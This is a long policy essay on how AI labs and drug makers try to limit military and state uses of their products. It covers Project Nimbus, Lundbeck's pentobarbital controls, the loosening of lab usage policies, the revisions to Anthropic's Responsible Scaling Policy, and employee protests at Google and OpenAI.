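Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract from the 2021 tender that Microsoft lost. The contract appears to deny them the rights that Microsoft used. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a leaked final version forbids both companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. Israel asked for this because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the occupied territories.

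Google knew before it bid for Project Nimbus that it would have trouble supervising the customer. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report from January 2021 that warned Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. The internal report also estimated that the planned Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies as well as the state. A consultancy that Google hired advised it to withhold machine learning tools from the Israeli military.

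A later internal report noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". It also said that the government's requirements would override Google's terms if the two conflicted.

Under Nimbus, Google agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, similar to OpenAI's cleared staff. The team would receive information from the government that it could not share with Google. Those employees might learn of a misuse that the company's leaders would never hear about. Whether cleared staff help a supplier enforce its limits therefore depends on whom they are allowed to tell.

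Google says that Nimbus customers agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. However, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that, according to an Israeli government overview of the contract, only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. These may include parts of Google's usual policy, so Google's statement could be true but incomplete. Israel's finance ministry keeps the adjusted terms confidential, so outsiders cannot check. If the leaked clause is genuine, which terms apply matters less, because Google could find a breach and still have no right to stop it.

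Microsoft's case and Nimbus suggest that a supplier's enforcement rights depend heavily on what it signs before the work begins. Israel had bidders competing for a large contract, and it used that leverage to remove the suppliers' power to cut off its service. Google's lawyer told executives in 2020 that the contract would be "non negotiable".

### Drug makers and US executions

Drug makers have been trying to stop governments from using a product in a particular way for longer than cloud companies have. Early in 2011, several American states began using pentobarbital in lethal injections after the only US producer of their previous anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, stopped making it. The pentobarbital came from Lundbeck, a Danish company that sold it as Nembutal to treat epileptic seizures.

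Lundbeck objected but at first saw no way to intervene. That June, its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, said "no one controls the end use of any medicine" in the United States, according to Death Penalty News' *Lundbeck won't pull controversial drug* (2011). The company did not sell directly to prisons, so it could not refuse their orders. It also could not establish who had its product. Amnesty International USA reported that Georgia officials said they had obtained a different version of pentobarbital from a distributor, while Lundbeck said its drug had gone to the state.

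Within weeks, Lundbeck had redesigned its distribution to supply Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy programme that shipped each order straight to the buyer (Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse*, 2011). Lundbeck reviewed orders before shipment and refused those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Buyers had to promise in writing not to pass the drug on (Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*). The programme let Lundbeck see who its buyers were, hold them to a contract against resale, and refuse prisons while still supplying hospitals. Wiinberg said the company could not guarantee success but expected the controls to play "a substantial role", the Death Penalty Information Center reported.

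The controls cut off the manufactured drug, but slowly, because prisons could use what they already had. Texas's supply lasted until September 2013. When Lundbeck sold Nembutal to the American company Akorn at the end of 2011, it required Akorn to keep the restrictions. Other manufacturers adopted similar controls, and in 2016 Pfizer did so for its drugs that states used in executions.

Texas and other states then turned to compounding pharmacies, which the manufacturers did not control. These pharmacies mix drugs to order from raw ingredients, so they do not need the branded product. They were also small and sensitive to publicity. After the press named one that had supplied Texas in 2013, its owner asked for the drugs back, and the state refused. Other states switched to different drugs, including the sedative midazolam, which Oklahoma used in a botched execution in 2014.

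In 2013 Georgia made the identity of anyone who provides execution drugs a "confidential state secret", and other states passed similar laws. These laws shield the new pharmacy suppliers from protests, but they also prevent a manufacturer that doesn't want its drugs used in executions from finding out that its product or ingredients have reached a prison.

South Carolina's experience suggests that both the restrictions and the secrecy mattered. The state's execution drugs expired in 2013, and it said it could not buy more. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023, announced that September that it had obtained pentobarbital, and in September 2024 carried out its first execution in 13 years. Nationally, executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, but court rulings and a long decline in death sentences also contributed. Executions rose above 40 again in 2025.

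The manufacturers made executions harder for years, and in some states prevented them for a time, but they could not stop a state that was willing to change its suppliers, methods and laws. Military customers have similar options. Unit 8200 could reportedly move its data to another company's cloud, and Israel had already secured terms from Google and Amazon that prevented them from interfering. A military can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Such a model plays much the same role as a compounding pharmacy, since the original developer cannot see or stop its use.

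Labs have one advantage over Lundbeck, because very few companies can train a frontier model, while a small pharmacy can prepare pentobarbital, an old and simple drug. A limit that all of these companies enforced would be much harder to evade than one that a single lab enforced. Even then, a military could keep using any copy already installed on its own systems, as Texas kept using its stock of the drug. That copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

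## How published safety commitments are rewritten

A lab can rewrite its published policies at any time, without the second party's agreement that changing a contract requires. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each loosened a well-known promise since the start of 2024. Government customers stood to gain from several of these changes, though the companies mostly gave other reasons.

### Three relaxed limits on government use

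| Change | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason | Business at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No harming others, for example by developing or using weapons | Simpler rules that users could remember | OpenAI was opening its GPT Store and already working with DARPA |
| Anthropic's usage policy, June 2024 | The same restrictions for every customer | Selected agencies may use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis; bans on weapons and domestic surveillance stay | Beneficial government work that the general rules blocked | Anthropic was starting to sell to US agencies; its partnership with Palantir followed in November |
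| Google's AI Principles, February 2025 | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people; no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI | Google's parent company was planning about $75 billion of capital spending that year; the Pentagon award followed in July |

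OpenAI's old ban on military use covered everything an armed force might do with a chatbot, including paperwork and defending its own networks, so narrowing it to weapons was reasonable. But OpenAI had begun working with the Pentagon's DARPA while the ban was still in force, and narrowed it only afterwards. OpenAI's principles of July 2026 later loosened the remaining ban on weapons as well.

Anthropic kept its general policy but wrote exceptions into contracts with government agencies it selected. It openly said the exceptions were for government customers, which makes them the clearest case of accommodation in the table. The exceptions also seem to have grown. In June 2024, Anthropic said its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to governments, but by autumn 2025, according to Judge Lin's ruling, its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations. The rule may not have changed,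 since "malicious" may never have covered lawful operations by a state. Outsiders would need to read the contracts to know.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google pledged not to build technology whose "principal purpose" is injuring people. That wording still allowed the 2021 Project Nimbus contract, which was for general cloud computing. It would have been a bigger obstacle to Google's classified deal of April 2026, whose reported terms discourage target selection only when it lacks human oversight. Google had dropped the pledge by then, citing rivalry between countries. But a company that wants its own country to win that rivalry will probably end up selling to the country's military, so this reason is hard to separate from wanting the military as a customer.

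### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, mainly contains development commitments. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matches them with safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, is meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model.

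The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The wording had softened a little by version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), which called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

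Under version 2.2, the burden of proof lay with Anthropic. If tests were inconclusive about whether a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, traces the clause through the early versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, let it do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then also have to press the US government for regulation. The promise therefore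 already depended on competitors 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations.

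The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in the first group, but protection against hostile states stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) moved to the second. In version 2.2, Anthropic had required at least that level of security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that are "not hard commitments" but that it promises to grade itself on publicly. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose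 the board.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay until its own safety measures match theirs. These conditions are demanding, and the second fails if even one of those competitors falls short. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and each independently had a 70% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 17% of the time.

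Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Federal politics had also turned against regulation, and some higher safeguards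 might be impossible for one company. Researchers at RAND, for instance, consider security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks. A company can keep a promise to pause until a safeguard exists even if the safeguard is hard to build, but the pause would be long. Anthropic's real argument is that a long pause by one company would do more harm than good. Whether that is true depends on how much worse Anthropic's competitors would be and how much its own safety research is worth.

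### The edits that followed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Anthropic (2026) explains the first three on the policy's web page:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
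- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July) requires the company to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but fewer insiders can now check the full reasoning. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

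The threshold for automated AI research changed the most.

| Version | Test for crossing the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2, lower threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| 2.2, higher threshold | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Protect the weights against state-level theft, at minimum |
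| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Carry out its own safety plans and report on them |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but not if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | As in 3.0 |

These definitions mattered within months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR had seen an unredacted version of the August report. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied progress had sped up by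 a factor of 1.97, where the threshold is 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that the company had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

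Under version 3.0, the finding committed Anthropic to its own safety plans but not to a pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used version 3.0's threshold to measure whether a model had reached the higher threshold in version 2.2. Under the old policy, a similar finding about an actual model would therefore have required Anthropic to have security against state-level theft or pause until it did.

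Twenty days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's old policy might have required some of these steps, but the delay is voluntary, so the company can end it before reaching any particular standard of security.

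### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund first reacted "rather negatively" to version 3.0, then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but Anthropic believed it would then have lost its place in safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they think was the best option. They also mention an argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. The November finding fits this argument, as Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so would add little expense.

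They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that it largely grades its own work. They wanted more promises that do not depend on what competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models. These are good suggestions, because a competitor's recklessness would be a poor excuse for breaking either promise.

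They also worry about imitation. Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. To explain how such practices spread, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest. If good practices spread this way, a retreat by Anthropic could spread too.

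Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than quietly ignoring the old policy later, but he still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. His best evidence is what employees said about the policy. In an earlier online discussion, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who doubted that the company had said when it would pause, calling the conditions "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

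Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed for revision, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee, writes that in 2023 and 2024 many staff presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

Anthropic did not breach the policy's text by amending it, but the charge that it broke a promise is mostly right. The company benefited from people believing that its commitment to pause was firm. Some of them decided where to work or whom to support on that basis, and a right to amend in the small print does not undo that. Anthropic will probably amend the current policy too.

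*The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of November 2026, accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety released it the day before Anthropic's record stock market listing, and it has more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. It fits the November finding better, because Zinner found no announcement of that change outside the prospectus.

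### Customer pressure, rivalry or honest correction

The drafting history suggests that Pentagon pressure was not the main cause of version 3.0, although the policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Thomas says that staff were discussing something like the new policy by January 2025, half a year before Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, and that many could read similar drafts at least three months before the policy's release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had set one of the accompanying goals by 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. Mowshowitz was told that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the dispute could have affected the timing.

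The content of version 3.0 also suggests that customer pressure didn't cause the change. The Pentagon's known demands concerned Anthropic's two red lines, and version 3.0 changed neither. Customer pressure is still a possible explanation, because a military customer benefits when its supplier is less likely to stop releasing models. Good evidence for it would be an email in which an official objected to the pause, or a draft that became less strict after a meeting with the Pentagon.

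If rivalry was the cause, Anthropic should have loosened its commitments as it lost hope that others would match them, and should tighten them if others do. The first half fits the record, since Anthropic tied its safeguards to competitors' behaviour in 2024 and did so more openly in 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of pressure it expected to face. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals overtook it, had not yet arisen.

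It is still unclear whether rivalry now decides everything, but Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that it does not. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That also means Anthropic seldom has the clear lead that would oblige it to delay, so it probably did more than its policy required. But its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be very costly. Mowshowitz has promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage, and six weeks is a borderline case. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps delaying if a competitor releases a stronger model before Anthropic's security is ready.

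Honest correction would mean fixing rules that work badly, whether the fix makes them stricter or looser. Several of Anthropic's fixes came just as a rule was about to cost it something:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days.
- In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect.
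- In February 2026 it dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, two weeks after writing that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".
- In July 2026 it narrowed the test for doubled progress, a week before the date for which METR judged that its models might have passed.

The timing also has an innocent explanation, because people discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, a three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also tightened some rules, adding the first threshold for automated research in 2024 and strengthening outside review in 2026. But the stricter rules mostly add procedures, while the looser ones mostly affect when Anthropic must do something expensive. Someone revising the rules honestly, with no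 stake in the outcome, would probably have made a more even mix of changes.

Competition between labs therefore seems the best explanation for why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, though some of the changes to its thresholds seem to be honest corrections. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon more openly than any other lab, and the Pentagon may have had little to do with this retreat, Anthropic's largest. A lab can weaken its development commitments under competitive pressure while keeping its restrictions on use. Customer demand explains the exceptions Anthropic made for government customers in 2024, and probably some of the changes OpenAI and Google made.

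### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

A company can also leave a promise on its website without carrying it out. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments that companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023 into a detailed rubric and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

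The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the researchers could credit only what companies disclosed, a company that scored zero may have protections it hasn't made public, especially in security, where details can help attackers. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much the public can verify than of how companies behave.

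The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or slightly worse. These grades measure how good a company's practices are, so a company that promised little and kept its word could still do badly.

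There is some direct evidence about Anthropic's policy. In 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses besides the late tests. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from all of them to be minimal. More recently, it finished one of its non-binding roadmap goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged that the goal had been met.

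METR's November review was a tougher check, and it disagreed with Anthropic in print. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the removed material affected its conclusions.

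## What employees and ethics boards can enforce

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it could not make the company act on it. Employees have more leverage because a lab can't build or sell models without them. Google's staff pushed the company out of a Pentagon programme in 2018, but they could not stop a much broader deal in 2026. Ethics boards and internal reviews have blocked individual projects, but management has usually kept the power to overrule or replace them.

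### Where staff leverage comes from

A believable threat to resign raises what a lab would lose by agreeing to a customer's demand, which is C in the earlier model of refusal. Google's original contract for Project Maven was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. If ten engineers had quit over it and each had cost $1 million to replace, Google would probably have lost more than the contract paid. In the earlier example, a lab facing a $2 billion penalty would refuse only if C exceeded $1.2 billion, which would take more than 1,200 such resignations. Employees therefore have less leverage when a government threatens to penalize their lab.

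Some employees have far more leverage over a lab than others. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google's classified deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few people who are hard to replace drive its AI teams. He thought ten of those people might be enough to make it care.

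Even a small group is hard to hold together. Management can offer a few members large retention bonuses, and the rest may then doubt that anyone will leave. If ten people each independently have a 90% chance of holding firm, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time. Turner therefore built his plan around one person, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean.

Employees can also tell outsiders what they know. In 2025, after journalists used leaked documents to expose Unit 8200's phone recordings, Microsoft disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli defence ministry. That year it also dismissed employees who had protested on its premises. The protests kept the subject in the news, but the leak gave Microsoft specific facts it had to investigate. Employees lose most of this leverage when the work is classified, because few of them can see it and those who can are legally barred from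 describing it.

### Project Maven and the protests that followed

| Dispute | What staff wanted | Scale | Management's response | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Google to leave the programme | About 4,000 signatures and several resignations | Let the contract expire and pledged not to build weapons | Other companies took over the work; Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
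| Microsoft, army headset, 2019 | Microsoft to cancel a contract worth up to $479 million | Over 200 signatures | Refused | The army expanded the programme in 2021; Anduril took it over in 2025 |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Google to end its cloud contract with Israel | Sit-ins at two offices; nine arrests | Dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count | Google kept the contract |
| Google and OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Nearly 1,000 signatures | OpenAI signed a deal, then amended it; Google signed in April | Both deals remain |
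| Google, letter of 27 April 2026 | Google to refuse all classified work | Over 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal and defended it to staff | The deal remains; some staff have turned to unions |

Maven is the only clear win in the table, and its effects lasted for years. Google also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, partly citing its new AI principles, and the pledge in those principles survived for almost seven years. The protesters changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got its drone analysis from other companies. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft as the companies that took over the work, while The Next Web names Palantir, whose Maven system later ran on Claude.

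Microsoft's engineers objected to a headset that overlays information on a soldier's view, because it was meant to make soldiers more lethal. Chief executive Satya Nadella answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. The army then agreed to spend up to $22 billion on headsets over ten years. Microsoft eventually handed the programme to Anduril, but the protest probably had little to do with that decision, which came after soldiers had complained of headaches and nausea and Congress had cut funding.

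At Google in 2024, protesters occupied offices, including that of the head of its cloud business, and Google said they disrupted other people's work. Google then dismissed protesters, which made the next protest riskier. A month later, about 200 people at DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The Maven petition had drawn roughly the same share of Google's workforce six years earlier, so signatures from that share of staff are not enough on their own to move management.

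### The letters of 2026

The people who organised the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" said they had no ties to any AI company. They collected signatures while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's ultimatum, and by the evening of 26 February they had more than 160 from Google employees and 40 from OpenAI employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. When the letter had about 450 signatures, roughly half the signers had given their names (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported almost a thousand signatures.

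The signatories accused the Pentagon of playing the two companies off against each other, and argued that this could work only while neither knew the other's position. This describes the customer's bargaining position well. However, the letter could show only the employees' position, and executives sign the contracts. On 27 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and that night OpenAI announced its own deal.

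Google employees also sent a separate letter directly to Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner, who organised the letter, wanted Dean to know that colleagues would back him if he acted on that pledge. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported more than 100 signatures, and Turner says the letter reached about 250 within a day or two.

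On 9 March Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in filing an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a court case, in support of Anthropic. The brief seems to have had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported that it reminded officials of the Maven protest eight years earlier and added to their worry that Google might back out again. But officials who fear a supplier's staff can either offer better terms or insist on a contract that leaves the supplier less room to back out.

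By April, Google was close to signing a classified military AI contract. On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the organisers thought it unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. The signatories wrote that on classified networks such uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its current military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

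The February letter had asked for two limits, but the April letter asked for a refusal of all classified work. Such a refusal is easy to check, and lawyers can't weaken it with a vague phrase. But management can meet that demand only by giving up the contract. Turner signed, though he thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place.

News of the deal broke the same day. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat, and he says Google never announced it internally.

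### Why OpenAI amended its deal and Google did not

OpenAI changed its contract within three days, amid objections from its staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman publicly called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic". The employees' share of this pressure is hard to separate from the customers'. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying its limits "deserved more deliberation than they got". She announced this several days after the amendment, so her resignation did not prompt it, though management may have feared such departures.

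Altman had also made his position harder to defend by promising staff Anthropic's red lines and then publishing parts of a contract that did not contain them, which let anyone compare the two. Google gave its employees much less information. Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that the company would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, and a DeepMind researcher told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues still did not know about the deal a week after it became public.

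The Pentagon also gave up fairly little by accepting the amendment, because the weapons clause stayed the same. Staff and customers together could therefore win this modest change, whereas Google's employees were asking for something the Pentagon would have resisted much harder.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gave two explanations for employees' loss of leverage since 2018. She said that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened staff, and that after Maven the company made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A third explanation is that by April 2026, Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed and that refusing might carry serious legal and business risks.

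The layoffs probably explain why ordinary engineers are more cautious, but Google still competes hard for its best researchers. The closed forums matter less than they might seem, because DeepMind kept a discussion channel where more than 125 people reacted with a heart to one of Turner's messages against the deal, and he privately asked them for signatures. Still, the April letter at first drew signatures from only about 0.3% of the company's almost 200,000 employees, compared with nearly 5% of the workforce for the Maven petition. This comparison exaggerates the decline because organisers had weeks to collect signatures in 2018.

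The last explanation seems the most important. Rivals were also available in 2018 and took the Maven work, but nobody threatened to cut Google off from government business if it declined. By April 2026 its executives had watched the government do that to Anthropic, and they had a much larger military business to protect. Even a revolt as large as the one in 2018 might not have been enough.

Dean was the best test of Turner's theory about hard-to-replace people. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in the final deal that Dean never threatened to resign. That is plausible but far from certain. Dean might have made the threat and Google might have refused to yield, or the Pentagon might have rejected any binding limit, as Turner thinks it would have rejected the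 one he proposed. Dean left Google in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places his exit among wider troubles at DeepMind, and no public evidence ties it to the contract.

### What a union could add

Some DeepMind employees in London are trying to replace petitions with collective bargaining. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge, and they want the company to end its American and Israeli military contracts (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). In spring 2026, 98% of voters backed seeking union recognition, but only members of the Communication Workers Union took part (Computer Weekly), not DeepMind's staff as a whole (Fortune, 2026).

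Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a mediator (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body for such disputes, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. If they win the ballot, Google must legally respect the result. They would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people. Organising has become somewhat easier, since a new law gives unions access to workplaces and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

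Winning recognition would still not give staff a say over Google's customers. When a British employer has to recognise a union against its will, the law obliges it to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not military contracts. As a partial solution, the organisers want an agreement that lets employees refuse to work on certain projects for ethical reasons, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Such an agreement would cover employees' own work rather than Google's choice of customers, which is closer to what unions normally negotiate.

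A right to refuse a project protects the employee more than it restricts the company. Microsoft told its staff in 2018 that they could ask to move away from military work, and it kept selling to the military. Refusals would hinder the company only if so many people refused that a project could not find enough engineers. The right would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because someone who improves Gemini's reasoning for hospitals also improves it for the Pentagon.

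### Founding conditions, ethics boards and internal reviews

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out using its technology for "military or intelligence purposes", according to co-founder Demis Hassabis, quoted in Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google also promised an ethics board, but never said publicly who sat on it.

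Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition was binding, how long it lasted or who could enforce it. The founders were the obvious people to insist on it, but the sale made them Google employees, and Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement that removed Google's pledge. A condition gives staff little protection if the people who can enforce it can also agree to drop it.

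Hassabis had earlier tried to move DeepMind into a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then came to favour personal trust over formal rules, and doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". The history of Axon, which makes Tasers, gives his doubt some support.

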